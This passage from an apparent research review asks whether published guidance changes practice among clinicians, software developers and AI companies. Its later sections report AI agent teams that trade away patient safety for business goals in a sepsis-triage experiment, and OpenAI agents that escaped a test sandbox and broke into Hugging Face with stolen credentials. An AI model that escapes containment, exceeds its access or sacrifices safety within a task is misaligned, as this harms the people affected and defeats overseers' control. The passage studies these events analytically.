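| Gave birth vaginally | 14.5% | 11.8% | 25.3% |

Opinion leaders raised the rate of vaginal birth by 10.8 percentage points compared with the mailing, while audit and feedback did no better than the mailing. Lomas's team reported that trials of labour were 46% more common and vaginal births 85% more common with opinion leaders, figures that match a comparison with the other two groups combined. Compared with the mailing alone, the increases were 35% and 74%.

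However, the trial had only sixteen hospitals, and *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) found a unit of analysis error in it. There were about 156 women per hospital. If the intracluster correlation was 0.05, as in the earlier invented example, the confidence interval around the 10.8-point difference would be about ±11 points, which just includes zero. The true correlation might be lower, but the result is less certain than it would seem from the number of women.

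The audit may have failed because of its design. It gave feedback to whole departments, compared them with criteria they had chosen themselves, and apparently gave no doctor an individual score. An opinion leader could also ease the fear of lawsuits, which an audit can't. An obstetrician may feel safer offering a trial of labour if the most respected doctor in the hospital offers one too.

Flodgren and colleagues found a median gain of 10.8 points across all 18 trials of opinion leaders with usable figures. This is the highest recent median for any active method covered here, but the evidence behind it is weak. Five trials tested opinion leaders alone against no intervention, and 34 of their 37 outcomes came from three 1980s studies that the reviewers judged to be at high risk of bias. Most trials hardly described what the leaders did, so another hospital would have trouble copying it.

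Later attempts to increase vaginal births after a cesarean had mixed results. *Implementation of guidelines about women with previous cesarean section through educational/motivational interventions* reports that the rate rose from 18.1% to 23.1% after all 23 birth centres in one Italian region got opinion leaders and training, but the study had no control group. *OptiBIRTH*, a trial in 15 maternity units in Germany, Ireland and Italy, combined opinion leaders, audit, and education for women and clinicians. The rate went from 25.6% to 25.1% in the units with this package and from 18.3% to 22.3% in the control units, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Since the control units improved by 4 points without the package, the Italian region might also have improved without its program.

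### Payment and tailoring

Paying doctors to follow a recommendation can motivate them, and it can also free up time if the practice spends the money on staff. A Scottish trial in Rome's review paid 34 practices a small sum to review the records of patients on risky combinations of painkillers and blood thinners. Risky prescribing fell by 1.5 percentage points. The odds ratio was 0.63, which implies a starting rate of about 4%, so the rate fell by more than a third. The practices also got a visit from a pharmacist, newsletters, and software that identified the patients, so the trial can't show how much the payment contributed. The American veterans' clinics began prescribing more thiazides after hearing they might keep the savings, but that evidence is also only suggestive.

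Tailoring means finding out why clinicians don't follow a recommendation and choosing a method to match, as in Cabana's advice to diagnose before treating. For example, a practice needs a reminder if its doctors forget the foot check, but a nurse if nobody has time to do it. Tailoring depends on identifying the reasons correctly, though, and the Ontario team seems to have misjudged the obstacles to retinal screening.

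An English trial in Rome's review shows how much results depend on the problem being targeted. Researchers gave 178 practices audit and feedback, an outreach session and computer prompts, with different groups working on different problems. The share of patients with risky prescriptions fell by 1.1 percentage points. Diabetes control, blood pressure control and the use of anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat didn't improve. A doctor can stop a risky prescription with one decision, but controlling diabetes also depends on what the patient does every day.

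### Why the averages can't rank the methods

The order of the medians is not enough to show that opinion leaders work best or that mailing a guideline works better than auditing its use.

| Method and year of review | Median gain in points | Middle half of results | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials, 2020 | 4 | 1 to 9 | No intervention |
| Audit and feedback, current version | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | Control group, with other methods often added to the audit |
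| Educational outreach, 2007 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | No intervention |
| Educational outreach for prescribing, 2025 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 11.3 | Varied |
| Opinion leaders, 2019 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 | No intervention or another method |

The 2.7 points for audit and the 4 points for printed materials come from different trials, so the warning that Grimshaw's team gave about the 2004 medians applies here. If researchers used audits where adherence was already high, or for habits that several mailings had failed to change, audits would look weak even if they were the better method. The control groups differ too. In Lomas's trial, the control hospitals had already received the guideline, so the trial measured only what audit added to a mailing. The reviewers also calculated the medians differently, since each study counted once for printed materials but apparently not for audit.

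Using weighted averages instead of medians would reverse the order. Audit and feedback would show a gain of 6.2 points, while the largest analysis by Grudniewicz and colleagues found practically no gain from printed materials. This comparison isn't fair either, because Grudniewicz's team included only primary care, but it shows that the order depends on the choice of average. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign practices with the same problem to either a mailing or an audit. Lomas's trial came close and found no advantage for audit, but it included few hospitals, and its audit lacked several features that Ivers's team now recommends.

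### Are several methods better than one?

Many people in the field believe combined methods work best. *The effectiveness of clinical guideline implementation strategies* (2008) is an influential statement of this view. It is an overview of 33 systematic reviews covering 714 studies and 22,512 clinicians, and it concluded that combined methods, interactive education and reminders were effective, while lectures and passive dissemination were ineffective.

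The overview's conclusion about passive dissemination is out of date, because the overview covered reviews published between 1987 and 2007 and so missed all three Cochrane estimates of 2 to 4 points for printed materials. Its conclusion about combined methods conflicts with the 2004 review by Grimshaw's team, which found no relationship between the number of methods and the size of the effect.

Newer reviews offer some support for combining methods. In the audit trials, gains were larger when researchers added more methods. In the outreach studies that Rome and colleagues summarized, 68% of outcomes improved significantly when visits were combined with another method, compared with 34% when they weren't. The median gain was 5.4 points with another method and 1.6 points without one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. SUPPORT Summaries also reports that outreach may be more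 effective when clinics change how they organize care.

However, these comparisons are between different trials, and researchers with enough money for three methods may also have better data, keener clinics and more time. Trials that compare one method alone with the same method plus another are more convincing, and these often show no benefit from the addition. Group teaching added nothing to alerts in either of the trials described earlier. In two Irish trials, a visit added nothing to a mailed report on the doctor's own prescribing. In American nursing homes, a mailed toolkit did as well alone as with feedback and visits. Opinion leaders are the main exception. Adding them to other methods produced a median gain of 7.1 points, though the middle half of the results ranged from -1.4 to 19.

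Both sides could be right if combinations help only when the methods address different barriers. In an invented example, 70% of doctors accept a recommendation and remember it for 60% of eligible patients, so adherence is 42% (0.7 × 0.6). A visit that raises acceptance to 80% brings adherence to 48%, and a reminder that raises remembering to 80% brings it to 56%. Using both brings it to 64%, a gain of 22 points, which is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains of 6 and 14. But if every doctor already accepted the recommendation, the visit would add nothing to the reminder. Knowing which barrier each method addresses is therefore probably more useful than counting the methods in a package.

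*Effectiveness of Knowledge Translation Strategies for Guideline Implementation* (Torabiardakani, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to update a 2022 overview of 36 reviews. The team criticizes the older work for vote counting. Their overview will rely mainly on the more trustworthy reviews, report how many trials those reviews share, and assess each package of methods as a whole. This should show more reliably which packages work. But the team won't reanalyse the original trials, so the overview can't show which parts of a package were unnecessary unless existing reviews already report this.

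### What a change in practice costs

An unnecessary part matters because somebody has to pay for it. Mason, Freemantle and colleagues (2001), in *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals?*, showed how to include that expense when judging whether a treatment is worth promoting. A simplified version of their calculation uses these quantities:

- $c$ is the treatment's own cost per unit of health, such as a year of life gained;
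- $I$ is the cost of the method per practice;
- $n$ is the number of eligible patients per practice;
- $\Delta a$ is the change in adherence, as a proportion;
- $b$ is the health gained per patient treated.

The method leads a practice to treat $n \Delta a$ more patients, who gain $n \Delta a\, b$ units of health between them. Treating them costs $c$ for each of those units, and the method costs $I$. Dividing the total cost by the total health gained gives

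$$\text{cost per unit of health} = \frac{I + n\,\Delta a\, b\, c}{n\,\Delta a\, b} = c + \frac{I}{n\,\Delta a\, b}$$

Mason's team calls the last term the "loading factor". It is always positive, so including the cost of getting doctors to use a treatment makes the treatment less cost-effective than it looks in a trial of the treatment alone. This extra cost is small when the method of changing doctors' behaviour is cheap, many patients are eligible, adherence rises a lot, or each patient benefits greatly.

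The table gives an invented example with 50 eligible patients per practice and a health gain of 0.05 units for each patient treated.

| | Mailing | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per practice | 5 | 500 |
| Gain in adherence | 4 points | 6 points |
| Extra patients treated per practice | 2 | 3 |
| Health gained per practice | 0.1 units | 0.15 units |
| Added cost per unit of health | 50 | 3,333 |

The mailing looks like a bargain, although the visit gains 50% more health. Replacing the mailing with a visit costs another 495 per practice and gains another 0.05 units, or 9,900 per extra unit. That might still be worth paying for a very good treatment, but it is three times the cost per unit that the table appears to show.

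If the mailing has no effect, the manager spends 5 per practice without improving anyone's health, the mailing's cost per unit is undefined, and only the visit helps. Even a small effect changes the result sharply. If the mailing raises adherence by half a point, about the most that the statin results from the Ontario toolkit allow, it adds 400 per unit, still much less than the visit. Even a mailing that will probably fail can be worth sending, since one with a one-in-ten chance of raising adherence by 4 points, and otherwise no effect, would add 500 per unit on average.

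This makes mailings look too good because it leaves out the time doctors spend reading them. Suppose each practice has three doctors whose time is worth 100 an hour. If each spends 10 minutes on the mailing, its cost rises from 5 to 55, and with a half-point gain it adds 4,400 per unit. If the visit takes each doctor half an hour, its cost rises to 650, and it adds 4,333 per unit. Under these assumptions, a mailing with a half-point gain is no better value than a visit.

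Mason and colleagues applied their method to an outreach program in England, in which community pharmacists visited general practices in 1997 and 1998. The visits cost $608 per practice for each guideline and raised adherence by an estimated 5.2 points (confidence interval 1.7 to 8.7). One guideline recommended drugs called ACE inhibitors for heart failure. The treatment cost $2,156 per year of life gained, and the visits added $446, for a total of $2,602. The visits were clearly worthwhile, because a practice had about 55 eligible patients a year and each one treated gained almost half a year of life.

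The other guideline advised doctors to choose older antidepressants over newer ones, which cost $75 more per episode with no demonstrated benefit. Changing one patient's prescription through visits cost $82, so the program would have lost $7 each time. In practices with one or two doctors, the visits raised adherence by 13.5 points and would have saved an estimated $5 per patient, though the estimate ranged from a saving of $30 to a loss of $82.

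These figures assume that the effect of the visits lasts a year, and they exclude doctors' time and the cost of writing the guidelines. Such figures are rare. For *IS IT COST-EFFECTIVE TO CHANGE THE BEHAVIOUR OF HEALTH CARE PROFESSIONALS?*, Kusel, Costello and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2010 and found only 12 economic evaluations of attempts to change clinicians' behaviour. None of the 24 opinion-leader trials in the 2019 review reported costs, so we don't know whether the method with the highest median is good value.

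Software could change these calculations, because serving one more patient costs very little. The Kenyan assistant's language model cost $0.04 per patient, and antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so the model's fees would be $8 per failure prevented. But the interval around that estimate runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, and the fees exclude the cost of building the system, connecting it to the records and checking its advice.

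## What happens when software and AI developers are given published guidance?

Medical researchers have run hundreds of trials of ways to change doctors' practice, but there is far less comparable evidence on software developers. One experiment found that showing developers a code of ethics made no detectable difference to what they said they would do. Several others found that asking developers directly for secure code made a large difference. The evidence on AI companies has no control groups, and it mostly covers what companies disclose, not how they build their systems.

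### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics that it describes as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code serves that purpose. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 scenarios, most adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

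The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had the code (43%) said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't have it (38%).

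The experiment was too small to show that the code is useless. The 95% confidence interval around that 5-point difference is about ±19 points, so the code could have made developers up to 13 points less willing to cheat. The experiment could not have detected an effect of 4 points, the average for mailing a guideline to doctors. The control group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the text of the code added to that statement. It recorded what people said they would do, and doctors often say they would do better than they actually do. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier experiments with codes of ethics in other fields had conflicting results.

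Of the 105 professionals, 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organization. But only 51 had heard of the ACM, and 39 of those knew that it had a code.

A news story may have had more influence than the code. The researchers asked the 63 students afterwards whether they had recognized any real events, and 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this is only a hint, but it fits the hormone therapy case, in which newspapers helped to change practice.

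### Asking developers to store passwords securely

A website that stores its users' passwords as plain text exposes all of them if someone steals the database. Developers should store a hash instead, which is a scrambled version of the password that is hard to reverse. They should also add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. The American standards agency NIST publishes guidance on how to do this.

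Alena Naiakshina, a security researcher, and her colleagues ran a series of experiments on whether developers store passwords securely. In the first, reported in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017), they paid 20 computer science students to spend a day adding a registration function to a social network. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. All 20 could look up anything online. The researchers scored the code from 0 to 7, with 6 meaning industry best practice. Four of the ten students asked for security scored 6, and all ten of the others scored 0.

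*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. More than half of the students who hadn't stored the passwords securely said they would have done so for a real employer. The researchers therefore posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers to write the same kind of code (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019, *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*). *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work with freelancers who knew they were in a study.

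| Developers | Secure when asked for security | Secure when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017 and 2018 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real, 2019 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study, 2020 | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

Adding up the rows gives 63% with the request and 15% without it, a difference of 49 percentage points. The second row leaves out a freelancer who suspected the job was a study, and counts only each developer's first submission.

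Part of the gap in that row may come from which freelancers accepted the job. Of the 51 whose offer mentioned security, 25 accepted, compared with 23 of the 32 whose offer didn't. Freelancers who felt unsure about security may have turned down offers that mentioned it, which would leave a more skilled group. This can't explain the similar result among students, because the researchers assigned them to a version of the task after they had signed up.

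The request told developers what the client wanted but not how to do it, so it wasn't guidance. Instructions were online for both groups. The developers who received no request therefore show what can happen when good guidance exists but nobody asks developers to do what it describes. The experiments don't measure the effect of publishing the guidance, because they had no group without access to it.

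The request also didn't replace the guidance. It gave developers a reason to store passwords securely, but some still didn't know how. The 2019 study set a low bar for "secure", since any form of hashing passed. Of the 13 freelancers who cleared it after a request, only five scored 6. Another five used unsalted MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Four of the eight who failed used Base64, which only rewrites the password in a different alphabet, so anyone can convert it back. One of those four called the result "very tough to decrypt".

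Built-in tools helped with that problem. Half of the 40 students used Spring, a programming framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords, and the rest used a framework without one. Among the students who protected the passwords at all, every Spring user but one scored 6, while users of the other framework scored from 2 to 6. But no Spring user successfully used the function without being asked to protect the passwords. The function was optional, like a reminder that a doctor has to switch on, and the researchers couldn't find any framework that stored passwords securely by default.

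Sometimes a much smaller prompt was enough. In a pilot for the first study, some students who hadn't been asked to write secure code finished their work, read a questionnaire about password security, and then went back and made their code secure. They evidently had the skill but hadn't thought to use it. Naiakshina and colleagues also cite an experiment with 53 programmers in which a security tool showed a warning and advice when someone wrote unsafe code. Of those who saw the warning, 73% improved their code.

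Like doctors, developers overstate how well they follow guidance. In the 2019 study, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had just submitted code that did not store them securely.

*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports on a further experiment with professionals employed by companies, which helps address the possible objection that students and freelancers tell us little about engineers at a large company. The professionals wrote more secure code than the students and freelancers, but the request and the built-in function made a difference for them too.

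### Developers who looked up a standard

Another password experiment comes closer to testing written guidance. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password, and told 61 of them to first write a specification, a description of how the code should behave. Those 61 averaged 1.03 out of 7, compared with 0.47 for the rest. The difference was statistically significant, but only two of the 138 developers reached the best-practice score of 6.

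Afterwards, 36 developers (26%) said they had consulted a standard or guide. They averaged 0.94, compared with 0.64 for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them had read something less formal than a standard. At least 12 developers seem to have used Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions.

Hallett and colleagues conclude that lists of what developers must do "are not working", but their experiment mostly shows that developers don't consult guidance on their own. Three-quarters of the developers didn't look for a list, and nobody gave them one. If the researchers had given NIST's recommendations to a random half of the developers, we would know whether the recommendations help those who read them. The participants were also not typical of a technology company, since 78% reported little or no experience with cryptography.

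All of these experiments are at least five years old, and people wrote the code in all of them. They are useful as history because they measured what developers did or chose, but they are a poor guide to a company where AI systems write most of the code.

### Promises to the White House

AI developers have also received published guidance, usually along with political pressure to accept it. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, seven of which signed in July and eight in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under three duties: making products safe before release, securing models and systems, and earning the public's trust.

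Signing corresponds to adoption in Pathman's model, the step before adherence. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could sign it, keep releasing models at or below that level, and change nothing without breaking its commitment.

Even perfect adherence would be weak evidence that a document can change what companies do. The companies signed publicly at a government's request, and the commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. A company that expected regulation might have made the same changes without signing anything. Some of the commitments may also describe what companies were already doing, in which case they could adhere without changing anything.

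### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, provides the longest-running measurements of AI companies. A foundation model is a large AI model with many uses, such as the one behind a chatbot. The index scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data or how much computing power it used. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure, so the index is also a detailed guideline on what to publish.

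AI developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Both changes are imperfect measurements. For the first edition, the researchers collected public information and invited companies to dispute their scores. For the second, they asked each company to submit a report, then spent months discussing the disclosures with company employees. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. This process looks more like audit and feedback with a visit added than like passive dissemination. The second edition also had a selection effect, because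 it covered only the 14 companies that agreed to submit a report.

The 2025 edition changed the indicators and the list of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, adds that the researchers made several indicators harder to meet. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. The score could therefore fall from 58 to 41 even if every company disclosed as much as before.

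Some of the decline is probably real, though. New companies with low scores can't explain all of it, because six companies that appeared in both editions lost an average of 15.5 points, ranging from 2 (Amazon) to 37 (Mistral). The researchers also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline in 2025 after an improvement the year before, but it probably relies on the same scores, so it isn't independent confirmation.

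If the 2024 gains depended on researchers pressing each company for a report, they might fade when companies stop cooperating, even though the indicators have stayed public throughout. But three yearly averages, each calculated differently, aren't enough to show that the gains depended on this pressure.

A higher score also doesn't mean that a company has changed how it builds AI. In 2024, several companies gained points without changing their practices, by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Disclosure can lead to better practice if customers or regulators act on it, but the index doesn't measure whether they do.

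The companies were also under other pressures. The European Union and California had passed AI transparency laws before the 2025 edition came out, while copyright lawsuits gave companies a reason to say less about their training data, one of the subjects they are most secretive about. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about things like their usage policies. The code may have led them to disclose more, or companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign.

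Five companies in the index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking may bring the worst performers up to the average without pushing anyone above it. There were hints of the same weakness in the audit and feedback trials that used comparisons with an average.

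### Written guidance for coding agents

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They do much of this work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. If someone puts a guideline's text into an agent's instructions, awareness, the first of Pathman's four steps, is nearly automatic. The agent still may not act on the text.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100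 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of these means treating at least 27 people, which costs at least

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose which one to sacrifice.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Teams usually sacrificed more safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gaps were smaller in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation.

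The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and gave every coder a copy. In another, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with the authority to fix problems anywhere in the project. The table gives each remedy's gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across five models.

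| Change to the team | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The document helped on average, but its estimated effect varied by model and task. On the sepsis task, the effect ranged from a gain of 5 points with Sonnet 4.6 to a gain of 54 with Mythos Preview. On the news task, it ranged from a gain of 9 points with Opus 4.7 to a loss of 4 with Mythos Preview, the model that had gained most on the sepsis task. Combining the document and lead was the most reliable remedy.

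The two remedies seem to work in different ways. The researchers used another AI model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each gain these three behaviours could account for:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{M_0 - M_3}{M_0}$$

Here $M_0$ is the gain in safety score, and $M_3$ is the gain that remains after adjusting for the three behaviours. For the safety lead on the sepsis task, $M_0$ was 26.4 points and $M_3$ was 6.4, so the behaviours explained 76% of the gain. They explained about 6% of the gain from the document. Agents with a document didn't test the program more often or notice more harm. They probably made more cautious choices within their own part of the work. The researchers assigned the remedies at random but only observed the behaviours,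 so the evidence for these shares is weaker than the evidence for the gains.

Other written instructions helped less. In one version of the experiment, every coder's instructions made it personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In another, agents reviewed each other's work with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. An agent can evidently be given a safety instruction and still leave the problem to other agents. The same may happen in a clinic where every doctor has read that diabetic patients need an annual foot check but assumes a colleague has done it.

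The manager wrote the document for one project, knowing both of its goals, and gave it to each coder along with the coder's task, so the 15-point gain doesn't measure the effect of publishing guidance. The document was more like a hospital's own treatment protocol than a guideline mailed to clinicians. A general document from an outside organization would be less specific, and it would reach the agents only if someone at the company chose to include it. The gain also reflects a change of priorities, not better engineering, since a safer program necessarily scored lower on the business goal.

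The study also has narrower limits. It used only Claude models, Anthropic's fellowship program supported it, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The tasks were small and artificial, but Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, proposals scored higher on ethics with an independent ethics lead than with a single agent, and a lead combined with a document did best.

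### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured whether a published AI safety synthesis changed the practices of a frontier developer, a company building the most capable AI systems. Such a study is hard to do from outside because it requires a record of what a company did before and after publication, and these companies are secretive. In medicine, researchers can get this record from prescriptions and discharge data. AI companies publish many safety evaluations of their models, but Wan and colleagues found that the evaluations often give too little detail about methods for others to reproduce the results.

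## Would AI safety syntheses change developers' practice without other levers?

Since nobody has measured what a published synthesis does to a frontier developer, we have to reason from other fields. Medicine has the most evidence, and the argument from it runs as follows:

1. Publishing guidance without any other lever seldom changes what clinicians do by much.
2. AI developers resemble clinicians in the respects that explain this.
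3. So publishing AI safety syntheses without any other lever will seldom change what AI developers do by much.

A lever is anything beyond information that makes following guidance easier, or that rewards, checks or requires it.

The evidence supports the first premise if it means that publishing guidelines alone doesn't change clinicians' practice by much, rather than not at all. A typical mailing raised adherence by about 4 percentage points, the large Ontario trials found no effect, and the fast changes after the hormone and dexamethasone results came with news coverage or government backing. The second premise, that AI developers would respond as clinicians do, is much less certain. Doctors depart from guidelines because they forget, run out of time, disagree, meet reluctant patients, or wrongly believe they already comply. An AI company might have few of these problems and still ignore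 a synthesis for commercial reasons.

### A synthesis with nothing to adhere to

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a prominent example of a synthesis. Governments started the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with guidance from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how developers and others can manage those risks.

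The report is mainly for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its tables list dozens of methods, such as threat modelling (working out in advance how someone could misuse a system) and bug bounties (paying outsiders to report flaws), with a note that not all of them will suit every developer. This makes the report closer to a systematic review than to a clinical guideline. A researcher couldn't calculate a company's adherence to it, because it contains no instructions for companies to follow.

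Bengio and colleagues identify a gap in the evidence on how to "effectively encourage or enforce mitigation adoption across diverse actors". They also say that researchers don't know how far companies keep their voluntary commitments, or what stops them from keeping them fully. Medicine had similar gaps in its evidence before the trials of the 1980s and 1990s.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites other syntheses, including a preliminary report by a United Nations scientific panel, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, and a risk management framework from a Shanghai laboratory and the organization Concordia AI. A developer who wants to follow expert advice must first choose whose advice to follow. Chinese doctors complained of the same problem with their guidelines.

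### A dozen companies instead of thousands of practices

The Ontario toolkit went to doctors in about 4,000 practices. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, which describes how a company will manage serious risks as its models become more capable. A team that writes a synthesis could visit all 12, and a single decision could change how a model used by hundreds of millions of people works. Having few decision-makers probably also helped dexamethasone spread quickly in British hospitals.

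The outcome is also less predictable when there are few decision-makers. If a mailing persuades 4% of 4,000 practices, 160 of them change. A synthesis that has a 4% chance of persuading each of 12 companies will probably persuade none, though it has about a 39% chance of persuading at least one. An average gain of 4 points means little in that situation, because the result depends on whether a particular company changes a particular policy.

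The decision also belongs to a firm rather than to the person who reads the document. In Ontario, the doctor who opened the envelope usually also wrote the prescription. In an AI company, a safety researcher may read a synthesis and agree with it, but an executive decides whether to adopt its advice, and engineers on another team have to carry it out. Pathman's four steps are then split among different people, and a company can get stuck between any two of them even if nobody disagrees with the advice. But a company can assign staff to the problem full time, which an overloaded family doctor can't.

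### Developers already know much of what a synthesis contains

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the International AI Safety Report. People also move between the groups that write such documents and the companies that read them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI.

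A developer's safety staff could understand a synthesis, trust its authors and argue for it internally, like the opinion leaders who did well in the hospital trials. But they probably already know most of what it contains. The Ontario doctors also knew the advice on eye screening and said they intended to follow it, and a card repeating it had no detectable effect. A synthesis may do more for small developers without a safety team, because they are more likely to learn something from it.

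A company can know about a precaution and still carry it out badly. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing, or running an AI agent in an isolated environment, as an effective way to limit the harm it can do. OpenAI evidently agreed, since it used a sandbox for its cybersecurity tests. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. In Pathman's terms, OpenAI was aware of the practice, agreed with it and had adopted it, but failed at the last step, adherence.

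### Who pays for following the advice

Following a guideline usually takes a doctor a few minutes, but an AI company may have to delay a release to follow safety guidance. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that does this risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Smaller precautions have drawbacks too. Filters that block harmful requests use extra computing power, and a sandboxed agent can't complete some tasks.

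Some safety techniques also make the product better. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, makes models more helpful as well as less harmful. It has become the main way to fine-tune them. A company has a reason to adopt such a technique whether or not a synthesis recommends it.

A simple model shows why the distinction matters. A company that considers only its own interests will adopt a precaution if

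$$B + sH > C$$

Here $B$ is the precaution's benefit to the product, $H$ is the harm it would prevent, $s$ is the share of that harm that would fall on the company, and $C$ is the cost, including lost sales. The precaution is worthwhile for society as a whole whenever $B + H > C$. Suppose $B = 10$ and $C = 50$. The table gives the precaution's value to the company, $B + sH$.

| What the company believes | It bears 10% of the harm | It bears 30% of the harm |
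|---|---|---|
| The precaution prevents harm of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| The precaution prevents harm of 300 | 40 | 100 |

A synthesis can change the company's estimate of the harm, which moves the company down a row. A liability law can make it pay for more of the harm, which moves it one column to the right. In this invented example, both changes together are enough, but either one alone is not, because 40 is still less than 50. The example suggests that syntheses have more effect on a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes, so it doesn't support dismissing them.

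Companies also consider interests other than their own, and staff who care about strangers effectively raise $s$. In 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold in their own frameworks. Bengio and colleagues describe risk management at that time as still largely voluntary, so companies do sometimes accept the cost of safeguards without a court order. But these developers were following their own documents, which suggests that outside advice is most likely to change practice when a company copies it into its own framework.

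### Thin evidence, fast ageing and no agreed score

Medical guidelines and AI safety guidance both often rest on weak evidence. Most recommendations in the main heart guidelines lack solid trial evidence, and doctors follow many of them anyway. The evidence on AI precautions is weaker still, since researchers have hardly measured how well any of them prevent harm in real use. Companies also keep much of the best evidence to themselves. A panel writing a heart guideline can read the published trials, while people writing an AI synthesis often can't see the test results they would need to judge whether a safeguard works. A company that rejects their advice may be better informed than they are, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is.

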